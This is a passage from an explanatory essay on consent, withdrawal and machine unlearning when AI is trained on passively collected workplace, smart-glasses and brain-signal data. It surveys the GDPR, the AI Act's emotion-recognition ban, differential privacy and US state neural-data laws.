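These remain allegations. Judge William Orrick refused to block the layoffs while the workers' claims were before private arbitrators, whom Meta's employment agreements require instead of a court. Carrier Management (2026) reports that, according to the workers' lawyers, he still recognised "serious questions" about Meta's conduct. In August he was more sceptical. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that the evidence so far had not persuaded him that the workers were likely to succeed.

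Even if the allegations are false, they show why a promise not to use recordings in performance reviews is not enough to make employees feel free to refuse. An employee deciding whether to pause the recording also has to wonder who can see that she did. Meta could have promised to keep no record of who paused, or at least to hide that record from managers.

### Why European law distrusts an employee's consent

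Meta didn't install the software on its European employees' computers. Under the GDPR, consent has to be free, and a person who can't refuse or withdraw without suffering for it hasn't consented freely. Courts and regulators must also consider whether a company has made a contract depend on consent to data processing that the contract doesn't need.

European regulators think employees can rarely meet this standard, because they are likely to fear the consequences of refusing their employer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, describes an exception in its 2020 guidelines on consent. A film crew wants to film in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there for permission. They can refuse freely because anyone who would rather not appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building during filming and is not penalised.

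An employer that can't rely on consent may still be able to process the data lawfully. It might argue that its legitimate interest outweighs the effect on employees. But it would also have to respect purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of data collected for a different reason.

Meta already faces an objection based on purpose limitation, because its employees' messages cross borders. It told employees abroad that the tool would capture their emails and chats with US colleagues who had it enabled. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, argues that employees wrote those messages to do their jobs, and that feeding them to an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish regulator that European employees' data did not fall within the tool's "primary purpose". The regulator had not opened a formal investigation by 1 June, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s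 employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026).

### Emotions at work and in class

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban applies even if people consent, so an employer can't avoid it by getting staff to sign a form.

The Act makes an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind courts, this exception is narrow, so a system that monitors employees for burnout or depression remains illegal. Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so an employer may still use a system that warns a driver who is nodding off. The ban also doesn't stop a call centre from analysing its customers' emotions, because it protects only people who are there to work or study.

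The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which here means measurements of a person's body or behaviour. The ban therefore covers software that infers someone's mood from the way she types, but not from the words of her email. A school's online exam system may track a student's gaze to catch cheating, but it may not use her face to infer whether she is bored or upset.

As Meta describes it, the Model Capability Initiative infers no emotions, so the ban wouldn't cover it even in Europe. The earpiece is a harder case if an employer gives it to staff and the maker estimates from their brain activity how they react to the assistant's answers. The Act's preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion, so the maker probably couldn't legally estimate whether an employee was satisfied with an answer, but it might be allowed to estimate whether she had noticed a mistake. A decoder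 could use much the same brain response for both estimates, and a company would be tempted to describe its product in whichever way is legal.

Carolan reports that a Commission spokesperson, asked in May 2026 whether existing law could deal with a programme like Meta's, cited the ban. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would postpone the rules for high-risk systems but leave this ban unchanged.

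Without the ban, employers would be free to ask, and every employee who wanted to refuse would have to say so to the person who decides her pay. An employee who would like her employer to notice when she is stressed might call the ban paternalistic, but she can still buy a device to track her stress herself and keep the results private.

### People nobody asked

Some people have no chance to refuse because they don't know their data is being collected. Dozens of consumers are suing Meta, alleging that it secretly stores private videos from its smart glasses to train AI. They have added claims on behalf of bystanders who never agreed to the recording or the training, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

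Whatever the court decides about the facts, the wearer of the glasses can't consent for the man at the next table. On Healey's view, the wearer's consent cancels only duties that Meta owes to her. The man has no Meta account or settings page. If he notices a recording light and knows what it means, he can move away, but he can't learn from the light that the video might train an AI. People in public places put up with appearing in strangers' photographs, but they have less reason to expect a company to keep those pictures and train a model on them. Many of the places where people wear the glasses are also private.

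The earpiece's maker could largely avoid recording bystanders, such as the wearer's sister, by recording only while its assistant is talking. Those are the only times it needs the wearer's reactions to find out which of the assistant's answers she prefers.

Children may be bystanders too, but some will wear the device themselves. A young child can't give valid consent, so a parent has to decide. Researchers normally also ask for the child's own agreement (assent), and ethics committees expect them to take a refusal seriously. A company selling headphones for homework usually asks only the parent, who may want the focus score much more than the child does. The company could borrow a rule from the Dutch nursing home study, in which researchers would have treated a resident's resistance as withdrawal. If a child kept pulling the earpiece out, the company would stop recording for training, even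 if the parent had agreed to it.

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission restricted one form of bundling when it revised its privacy rule for children under 13. A company covered by the rule must let parents agree to its own use of a child's data without also agreeing to let it share the data with other companies, unless the service needs that sharing. The Commission said that sharing data to train AI requires this separate consent. But the requirement applies only to sharing, so a company that trains its own model on the data doesn't have to offer a separate choice.

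### When other people's consent is enough

Refusing may keep a person's recordings out of the training data, but the resulting model can still be used on her. An employer could build a stress detector from volunteers' typing, much as the earpiece's maker built its depression classifier, and then run it on the people who refused.

To do this, the employer needs data about the employees who refused, and it may already have some. One Meta employee analysed log files with the help of an AI model and concluded in a post that the company had attached its tracking tool to existing data security software. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate". But any employer that logs everyone's typing for security could run a stress detector on those logs, whether or not each employee had agreed to help train it. The EU's ban would forbid this, but it doesn't protect employees in the United States.

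It can be acceptable to apply what was learned from volunteers to people who didn't volunteer. Doctors treat patients with drugs that those patients never helped to test, and the patients are glad of it. The refuser objects that the employer used other people's data to find out something about her that she had declined to reveal. To respect her refusal, the employer has to avoid running the model on her as well as training it on her data.

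Even that may not protect her, because refusing can reveal something about her. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are badly stressed. If 90% of the others volunteer but only 20% of the stressed do, 170 people refuse, and 80 of them are stressed. A manager who knew these figures could infer that a refuser has a 47% chance of being badly stressed, compared with 10% for the average employee. A refusal reveals more when a larger share of the other employees volunteer. The company can prevent this by not letting managers see who refused.

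Hiding the names doesn't help an employee whose main fear is that an agent will take her job. If Bosworth is right that similar examples add little, the agent can learn nearly everything it would have learned from her from colleagues who do the same work. Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, told Carolan that Meta is less interested in individual workers than in "pooling together the labor of workers to train their algorithmic systems". An employee can withhold her own clicks, but preventing the company from using her colleagues' clicks to automate the job would probably require a collective agreement.

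## What can withdrawal achieve once a model has been trained?

A customer who refuses on day one keeps her reactions out of the earpiece maker's training data, but one who agrees and then withdraws at the end of month nine has already supplied about 2,190 hours of recordings, which the maker may have trained on.

Withdrawal matters less for explicit feedback, because someone who rates a chatbot's answers decides each time whether to give a rating, and can stop if she no longer trusts the company. The earpiece's wearer makes no such decisions after she signs up, so withdrawing may be her only other choice about the feedback. She also tends to withdraw late, because she has to remember the recording first.

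### What is left in month nine

Suppose the maker trains a reward model at the end of month six, uses it to train its assistant, and keeps recording. The wearer withdraws at the end of month nine. The maker could respond in four ways, each going further than the last.

| What the maker does | What this prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stops recording | Any data from month ten onwards | Nine months of recordings and everything built on them |
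| Also deletes the raw recordings | New analyses of them, such as depression screening | Her inferred preferences, her profile and the trained models |
| Also deletes the preferences and profile | Their use in future models, or in decisions about her | The models trained in month six |
| Also removes her influence from those models | Any further use of her contribution | Whatever the models have already done, and copies held by others |

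If the maker has not yet trained on the recordings from the last three months, it can simply delete them and the preferences it inferred from them, so neither will ever affect a model.

If the wearer presses a button marked "delete my recordings", the maker could still have the most useful data from her first six months. It doesn't need the raw recordings to train its next reward model, because it can use the stored entries that list her as preferring answer A to answer B. At 20 inferred preferences a day, it would have about 3,600 of these entries from that period. On hardware like Zander Labs', which is meant to keep raw brain activity on the device, the entries might be all the maker ever had.

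If her profile includes an estimate that she was depressed last spring, it may be the most revealing thing the maker holds. But it concerns only her, so the maker can delete it without affecting anyone else. The same is true of a small model tuned to her alone.

Measures that protect a customer's privacy can make her data harder to delete. If the maker has removed names and pooled everyone's recordings, it may be unable to find hers. It could label each customer's data with a random code and keep the list of codes elsewhere, but this would make the recordings easier to trace back to her.

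The shared models are the hardest to deal with, because they contain no separate record of her. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy techniques for AI, selective deletion is difficult because a model's parameters mix together all of its training data. The maker would also have to fix the assistant, which has already learned from the reward model and would not change if that model were replaced in month nine.

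If 100,000 customers contributed equally, the wearer's share would be 0.001 per cent, and the assistant would probably behave almost identically without her contribution. Whether that makes removal pointless depends on why she wants it. She may fear that someone could learn about her from the model, or she may not want to help build it. Having little influence on the model does not address the second objection, just as a company does not address an investor's request for her small investment back by saying it hardly needed the money.

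### Training the model again

Machine unlearning is the computer science term for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The surest method is to delete the person's data and train again from scratch. Her data then has no influence on the new model, provided the maker also starts from a version of the assistant that was not trained on it.

Retraining can be very expensive. *SoK* calls it impractical for large language models, whose training may take months. But the maker's reward model may be much smaller. The maker may also be able to retrain only the last stage of its assistant, starting from a copy saved before it used any customers' reactions.

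The maker also doesn't need to retrain after each request. Suppose that 1% of its 100,000 customers withdraw every month. Retraining for each of them would take 1,000 runs a month, but a single run every three months could leave out the data of everyone who had withdrawn since the last one. The wearer would wait up to three months for a model trained without her data. If the maker was going to release new versions that often anyway, leaving out her data would add little to the cost.

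Another method is to train the model in separable parts. *SoK* describes a scheme called SISA, which divides the training data into "shards", trains a sub-model on each and combines their outputs. The maker could split its customers into 20 groups of 5,000, train a reward model on each group and average the 20 scores. When the wearer withdrew, the maker would retrain only her group's model, which would take about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain all 20. For this to work, all her data would have to be in one group, and the maker would have to set up the scheme before month six.

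How much computation sharding saves depends on how many people leave. Handling a thousand requests separately, at a twentieth of a full run each, would take as much computation as 50 full runs. If the maker handled them in monthly batches, nearly every group would contain someone who had left, so nearly every sub-model would need retraining. Sharding is most useful when withdrawals are rare or the maker has promised to act on them quickly. Each sub-model also learns from fewer people, which may make it less accurate. An assistant trained on the sub-models' combined scores would still need retraining.

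### Adjusting the model instead

Approximate unlearning changes the existing model without rebuilding it. One method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step by adjusting the model's parameters to increase its error on the records it is supposed to forget, rather than reduce it. These methods take a fraction of the computation that full retraining does, but they don't guarantee that the information is gone.

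Developers usually check the result by testing the model's outputs. *RULER* (2026) describes three common tests. The model should still perform well on the remaining data. On the removed data, it should do about as well as a model retrained without them. A membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, should be right only about half the time. *RULER* reports that gradient ascent and four other approximate methods passed these tests but still left statistically significant traces in the models' internal representations.

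*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers, then tried to restore what the models had supposedly forgotten. It found that most methods had suppressed the information rather than deleted it. These models had to forget whole classes of images, so the results may not carry over to one customer's reactions among those of 100,000. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result, in which a few corrective examples reversed apparent forgetting.

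A trace inside a model doesn't mean that anyone can read the wearer's moods from it. It may show only that the model differs from one that was never trained on her data. But a maker could run the usual tests, get good results and tell her in good faith that her data no longer affected the model when it still did.

Certified unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee that the adjusted model is nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. So far the theory mostly covers simpler models than the neural networks behind a chatbot. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, concludes that the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods "remain poorly understood". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) accepts in its July 2026 draft guidelines on collecting data from websites that companies can't easily delete personal data from a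 trained model.

### Limiting each person's influence in advance

The maker could also act before month six by making sure that no single customer affects the model much. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) similarly proposes protecting the data before training, so that the protection extends to any later model.

The standard way to define such protection is differential privacy. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. A training method M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of models it might produce,

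Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less one person can change the chance of any outcome, and δ is a small extra allowance. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, an outcome with a 10% chance without the wearer's data can have at most about an 11% chance with that data. If ε is 1, the limit is about 27%. If ε is 10, the formula allows the chance to grow 22,000-fold, which is no protection in this example.

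Developers achieve this by adding noise. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) compared three techniques on language models trained to reproduce answers to the World Values Survey. One, DP-SGD, limits how far each record can shift the model at each step of training and adds random noise to the combined shift. Another, randomised response, changes some labels at random before training. For a choice between two answers, it keeps the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or 73% when ε is 1. At that setting, the maker would record the opposite of the inferred preference 27% of the time, so nobody reading an entry could be sure that it matched the wearer's reaction.

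The noise can make a model worse. With DP-SGD, one model's average error rose 58%, from 0.092 to 0.145, even though ε was 513 and the guarantee was practically worthless. Randomised response did better. In a second test, Qi and colleagues measured how closely a model's answers matched the spread of opinion in different countries. Ordinary training raised the score from 0.686 to 0.843. Randomised response achieved about 40% of that improvement with ε at 1 and about 96% with ε at 5. But an ε of 5 still lets one label make some outcomes 148 times as likely.

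The guarantee in these experiments covered single labels, but the wearer contributes thousands. Qi and colleagues explain that with randomised response, a person who contributes n records has a total ε of n times the ε for one record. If the maker set ε at 0.1 for each of her 3,600 preferences, her total would be 360, which gives practically no protection. To protect a person it records all year, the maker would have to limit her total influence on the model, however many reactions it collected, and add enough noise to hide that influence. Each further model trained on her data would weaken the guarantee again.

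Even strong differential privacy leaves the raw recordings on the maker's servers, where an employee or a hacker could read them. The maker can also still use other people's data to learn about the wearer, as it did with the depression classifier.

Differential privacy gives the maker an answer for a customer who withdraws because she worries about what the model reveals. If the model is almost the same as it would have been without her data, there is little to remove.

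### What withdrawal requires under research rules and the GDPR

When a participant withdraws, researchers often keep the data they have already used. They have a good reason in a drug trial, because the drug would look safer than it is if patients who suffered side effects could remove their results when they left. Researchers also cannot take back an average they have published. But some studies, such as McDuff and colleagues' phone study, let people who leave have all or part of their data removed.

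European law makes some allowance for research. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). According to its announcement, researchers may be able to refuse to erase data if erasure would make the aim of the research impossible or seriously impair it. An earpiece maker with 100,000 customers would find it hard to argue that erasing one customer's data would have either effect on its assistant.

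When a company processes personal data on the basis of consent, Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets the person withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. A maker that accepted a button press on day one couldn't require a letter in month nine. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so if the wearer's consent was valid, the training in month six remains lawful. The maker must stop relying on her consent from month nine, and she can generally require it to erase her stored data unless it has another legal ground for keeping the data.

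The law also applies to a trained model only if the model contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that trained models are not always anonymous, because information about people can remain in a model's parameters even if nobody designed it to reveal any. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about a person from it and the chance of obtaining such data by querying it are both insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide this case by case, and under the opinion, they should check whether the developer used techniques such as differential privacy.

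If the maker's reward model passes both tests, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so withdrawing consent gives the wearer no claim over the model under that law. If it fails either one, the maker is still processing personal data and needs a legal basis. The opinion doesn't specify what a company must then do when someone withdraws after lawful training.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine the company or order it to erase the data it processed unlawfully. Where that isn't possible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. The regulator can also consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

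Whether the first agreement was valid therefore still matters in month nine. A wearer who understood the training and later changed her mind can stop future processing, but may have no remedy for the model already trained on her data. A customer who thought the earpiece was only for music may never have given valid consent. If the maker had no other legal basis, training on her data was unlawful, and a regulator has stronger powers over the resulting model.

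The EDPB also lists voluntary safeguards for companies that train on personal data without asking for consent. One is to leave a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can exercise their rights while it still makes a difference. This would help the wearer too, because data withdrawn before training don't have to be unlearned. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary on the website guidelines, complains that the board admits how hard it is to make a model unlearn but doesn't always adjust its requirements to match.

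### American orders to delete models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models they built with wrongly obtained data. An early settlement covered algorithms derived from data illegally collected from Facebook users, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

The best-known case concerns Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on, but switched it on automatically for most of them. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those people's photos and videos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' uploads. Mintz reports that the company had 90 days to destroy the models and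 told the FTC in January 2022 that it had done so.

Deletion can come very late, and deleting a model does not undo what people have already done with it. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million photos of its users to Clarifai, a face recognition company, without their knowledge. Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. This followed OkCupid's settlement with the FTC, and nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

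These cases show that a company can remove everyone's influence by giving up the whole model. They are a poor precedent for a customer who changes her mind, because the FTC was responding to alleged deception. Destroying an assistant because one of 100,000 willing contributors withdrew would also waste what the other 99,999 had agreed to provide. A customer would have a better case if the maker had promised to remove her influence from its models and failed to, since one of the allegations against Everalbum was that it broke a promise to delete users' data.

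The FTC may also use the remedy less in future. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March that people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures".

### Does an irreversible use need stronger consent?

Consent is normally a waiver that people can take back, so a mistake in giving it usually does limited damage. Training removes part of this protection. One could therefore argue that the maker should meet a higher standard before training on someone's reactions than before merely recording them, for example by checking that she understands her contribution may be permanent.

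One reply is that people often consent to things they can't undo. A blood donor can't reclaim her blood after a transfusion, and someone who publishes a letter in a newspaper can't recall the printed copies. Neither has to pass a test first. If ordinary consent is enough for donating blood, it is hard to see why collecting a few thousand guesses about which answers someone liked should require more.

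The reply shows that irreversibility alone doesn't require stronger consent. But the earpiece differs from both examples. The donor gives blood in a single visit, watches it happen and knows roughly what it is for. The letter writer chooses every word before anyone else reads it. The wearer contributes for months without noticing, can't inspect what she has given, and may not know what the maker will train next. Donated blood can also be withheld for a time after it is given. Blood services ask donors to call if they fall ill soon afterwards, so that staff can discard the blood before it reaches a patient.

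People often publish carelessly. They post remarks online in seconds, other people copy them, and the consequences can last for decades. A defender of the maker could cite this as a reason to worry less about training, but it is as much a reason to worry about careless posting. Even a careless poster knows that she has posted something, unlike a person whose feedback is collected without her noticing.

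The argument also overstates how permanent training is. The wearer's influence lasts only as long as the maker keeps using models trained on her data, or others derived from them. A maker that regularly retrained from a clean copy, using only current participants' data, would remove her influence at the next release. It would have less need for stronger consent, because its use of her data would be largely reversible. A maker that chooses not to do this can hardly use the cost of unlearning to justify a lower standard of consent at the start.

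The stronger consent also doesn't have to come on day one, when the wearer knows least about what the earpiece will record. The maker knows roughly when it will train, so in month six it could tell her that it is about to use her last six months of reactions, that it may be unable to remove them afterwards, and that she can withhold all of them or only those from certain days. If she doesn't answer, it could leave her reactions out of that run and ask again before the next one.

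## What does the law require for brain and body signals?

Few laws would require the earpiece's maker to ask for the wearer's consent again in month six. Most deal with the start of collection, and the maker's duties at that point depend on where the wearer lives. In late 2026, it would need her consent in advance in Connecticut but not in California. In the European Union, it might be able to train without asking, on the ground that her interests don't outweigh its own.

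### Consent under the GDPR

A company in the EU needs a legal ground for processing personal data, and the GDPR lists six. One is consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The company must keep its request for consent clearly separate from other matters and be able to show that the person agreed. A single "I agree" that covers the warranty, the payment terms and the training of a chatbot on brain activity would probably not be valid consent.

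None of this requires the wearer to notice the recording afterwards, and the GDPR sets no date on which consent expires. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines, how long consent lasts depends on the context, the scope of the original consent and the person's expectations. The board recommends refreshing consent at suitable intervals, but only as good practice. If the processing changes considerably, the original consent no longer covers it, so the maker would need new consent for its depression classifier. If the recording stayed the same, it could in principle continue for years under the original consent unless the wearer withdrew it.

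### When a feeling counts as sensitive

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. A company may not process these without explicit consent or another specific exception. Neither emotions nor brain activity is on the list. Biometric data count only when a company uses them to identify someone, and the earpiece's maker doesn't need them for that because it already knows who its customer is.

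An inference that the wearer disliked an answer is therefore ordinary personal data, while an inference that she was depressed last spring is health data. If the assistant mentions a politician and the maker infers that the wearer disapproves of him, the maker has probably obtained data about her political opinions. The EU's Court of Justice interprets sensitive data broadly, and held in 2022 that publishing the name of an official's partner can count as processing it, because the name may indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation.

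The status of the raw recording is less clear. The GDPR's recitals treat information about a person's "physiological or biomedical state" as health data, which might include an EEG trace. A reading that broad would also cover a jogger's pulse. A cautious maker would get explicit consent for the recording itself, since the maker can't know what someone will later infer from it. If the wearer is at work or in class, the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions applies even with her consent.

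### Training without asking

Instead of asking for consent, the maker may try to rely on legitimate interest. The GDPR allows processing that a company needs for such an interest, as long as the person's own interests don't outweigh it. The data protection board accepted in 2024 that this can justify training an AI model, depending partly on what people reasonably expect. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on this basis. The maker would have a much weaker case, because the wearer, unlike those users, has not chosen to publish anything and may not expect anyone to train on her reactions.

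When a company relies on legitimate interest instead of consent, the person has to opt out rather than opt in. If they object, the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This safeguard is reasonable for someone who knows about the processing, but not for a wearer who has forgotten about it.

The earpiece's maker may also need consent under the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners. The directive requires a company to get consent before reading information from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service that person requested. The earpiece doesn't need to send brain recordings to its maker to play music. The rule probably also covers a website whose script reports visitors' mouse movements. But it governs only access to the device, so a company might ask for consent to collect the data and then claim a legitimate interest in training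 on them.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to cut companies' compliance costs, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The part that postpones AI Act deadlines has been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR amendments are still a proposal. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

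According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the member states' text would add an article stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Companies would still have to weigh people's interests against their own, and people could object regardless of the legal ground used. For special categories of data, the text would make an exception only for data that end up in the training set incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

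This exception would not help the earpiece's maker if brain recordings are health data, because the maker collects them on purpose. If they are ordinary personal data, the new article would strengthen the maker's case for training without consent. The GDPR leaves unclear which category an EEG trace belongs to, and the new article would make that question matter more than it does now.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the definition of personal data would stay the same. But under another new article, data with the names replaced by codes would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind them. The maker could then pass coded recordings to a chatbot developer, who could train on them outside the GDPR. The maker would still need a legal ground for handing them over.

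The member states would keep the consent rule for reading data from devices. They would also require companies to let people refuse with one click and to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. After a refusal, the maker could still ask the wearer for consent about three times a year.

The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the position "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), also thinks it would often make data easier to use at the expense of privacy. "Expropriation" seems too strong for a text that keeps the balancing test and the right to object. But the criticism is more persuasive for passive collection than for public posts, because people at least know they have made those posts.

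### Six American states

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. States have started passing their own laws. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) counted five state laws on neural data in July. Delaware's governor signed a sixth on 2 September, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*.

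*The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) sets out the definitions in the first four laws. The table relies on *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, for Vermont and on Delaware News, the state's press service, for Delaware.

| State | In force | Opt-in or opt-out? | What counts as neural data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Opt-in | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, if used or meant to be used to identify someone |
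| California | January 2025 | Opt-out from some uses | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, but nothing inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | October 2025 | Opt-in, perhaps only for companies that handle genetic data | Measurements of either system and associated data, but not pupil dilation, movement or breathing |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Opt-in | Measurements of the central nervous system |
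| Delaware | January 2027 | Opt-in | Listed as "neural data"; some inferences from other data are also sensitive |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Opt-in | Measurements of the central nervous system |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the network of nerves that connects them to the rest of the body.

Not all of the opt-in laws protect the earpiece's wearer. In Colorado, the maker probably wouldn't need special consent, because it uses her brain activity to judge chatbot answers and not to identify her. Victory doubts that Colorado's definition covers many consumer products. Montana added neural data to a genetic privacy law but, possibly by accident, kept that law's definition of the companies it covers, so the law may not cover a headphone company that never handles genetic data.

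In California, the maker can start training without her consent. She can tell it to limit its use of her neural data to what people would reasonably expect the service to need, but only if it uses the data to infer characteristics about her. Estimating which answers she prefers probably counts as inferring a characteristic.

Connecticut's law protects her better. The maker needs her consent no matter how few customers it has, and its privacy notice must disclose whether it uses personal data to train large language models.

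### Vermont's extra condition

Vermont will allow a company to process neural data only if the person agrees and the processing is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes for which the company collected the data. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement. Cooley concludes that a company with consent to collect brain data for a wellness app generally can't use that data to train another company's AI.

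Whether a company can train its own AI is less certain. Cooley thinks the maker of a focus-training app has a credible argument for using customers' data to improve that app. The earpiece's maker would find it harder to argue that it needs to train a chatbot in order to provide headphones. But it could name chatbot training as one of its purposes from the start, and argue that the training is necessary for that purpose. If courts accepted this, the extra condition would add little to consent.

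The maker could also appeal to an exception for using data internally to improve products, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026). The training in the earpiece case is internal, and the assistant is the maker's product. A broad reading of the exception would allow most of what the consent rule seems to restrict.

The law may not reach small companies either. It covers any company that processes the sensitive data of 3,000 Vermont consumers in a year, whatever its revenue, which Cooley calls a low bar. Only about one American in 500 lives in Vermont. If the maker's 100,000 customers were spread evenly across the country, about 200 would live there, and the company would need around 1.5 million customers to meet the threshold.

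As introduced, another Vermont bill, H.814, would have prohibited electronic devices from bypassing a person's conscious decision-making without consent. That might have covered an assistant that provokes reactions to learn from them. Legislators removed the provision, and the version they passed recognises a right to mental privacy but places no duties on companies.

### Written releases in Illinois, and bills in Congress

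Illinois has regulated biometrics since 2008. Before a company collects a person's biometric identifiers, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and get a written release, which may be an electronic signature. People can sue companies that break the law for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional.

The requirement to state how long is unusual and would help with passive collection, because the wearer would at least learn at the start that the maker planned to record her for years. But the law defines biometric identifiers as fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of the hand or face, which leaves out EEG and mouse movements. Eye-tracking software might be covered if it maps the geometry of the user's face. The law also accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment,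 which European regulators would hardly regard as free consent.

Two Illinois bills from 2026, SB 2994 and HB 5179, would regulate neural data and let individuals sue, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026).

The MIND Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would direct the FTC to study neural data and related signals such as eye movements and heart rate. It would not require companies to ask for consent. Another bill in Congress, the SECURE Data Act, could undo some state protections. EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) warns that the bill would broadly override state privacy laws and prevent states from strengthening them as technology changes. EPIC campaigns for privacy and opposes the bill. A single national rule would, however, spare companies from working with six definitions of neural data.

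### UNESCO and the OECD

UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and full transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees. In *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies*, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, Brian Nougrères, similarly urges states to treat neurodata as highly sensitive and to require informed consent for processing them.

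The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommended in 2019 that people have opportunities to choose how others use and share their brain data. Its October 2026 paper on neurodata puts more weight on context. LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, reports that the paper includes a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. Christina Michelakaki, an OECD analyst, said that companies use brain data in such different ways that a single set of rules is unlikely to work, and that governance becomes harder as data move "between actors and purposes". The recommendations LaCasse describes address this mainly by clarifying which company is responsible for the data and how to classify them. That would help a wearer find out whom to complain to, but it wouldn't let her choose how her data are used next.

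Jared Genser, who co-wrote the review of 30 companies' policies, said the 16 firms had dealt with medical device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. The regulators who enforce consent rules may therefore know little about the companies those rules cover.

The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* have a separate section on secondary use and renewed consent.

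### Should the law regulate the sensor or the inference?

Most of the American laws cover data based on their source. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, thinks this approach is necessary but far from sufficient. Many definitions leave out the peripheral nervous system, and companies can learn a great deal about people's mental lives from data that have nothing to do with nerves. Victory similarly argues that inferring someone's emotions from her pulse, breathing, sweat and speech is functionally the same as inferring them from her brain, and may reveal more.

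José Muñoz, a researcher at Harvard, argues in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) that rules based on use would protect people without halting basic research, where scientists now have to deal with definitions that vary from state to state. He begins with a Chilean case in which he had supported the plaintiff, former senator Guido Girardi. Girardi bought an EEG headset from the company Emotiv and accepted a privacy policy that let it keep his recordings and share them for purposes he had never specifically approved. Chile's Supreme Court ruled for him in 2023 even though he had accepted the policy. Much of the complaint was about what the company could do with the recordings later.

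The World Economic Forum (2025) also favours rules that don't depend on the technology. It wants specific criteria to determine when collecting data amounts to inferring someone's mental state, and more protection for more sensitive inferences.

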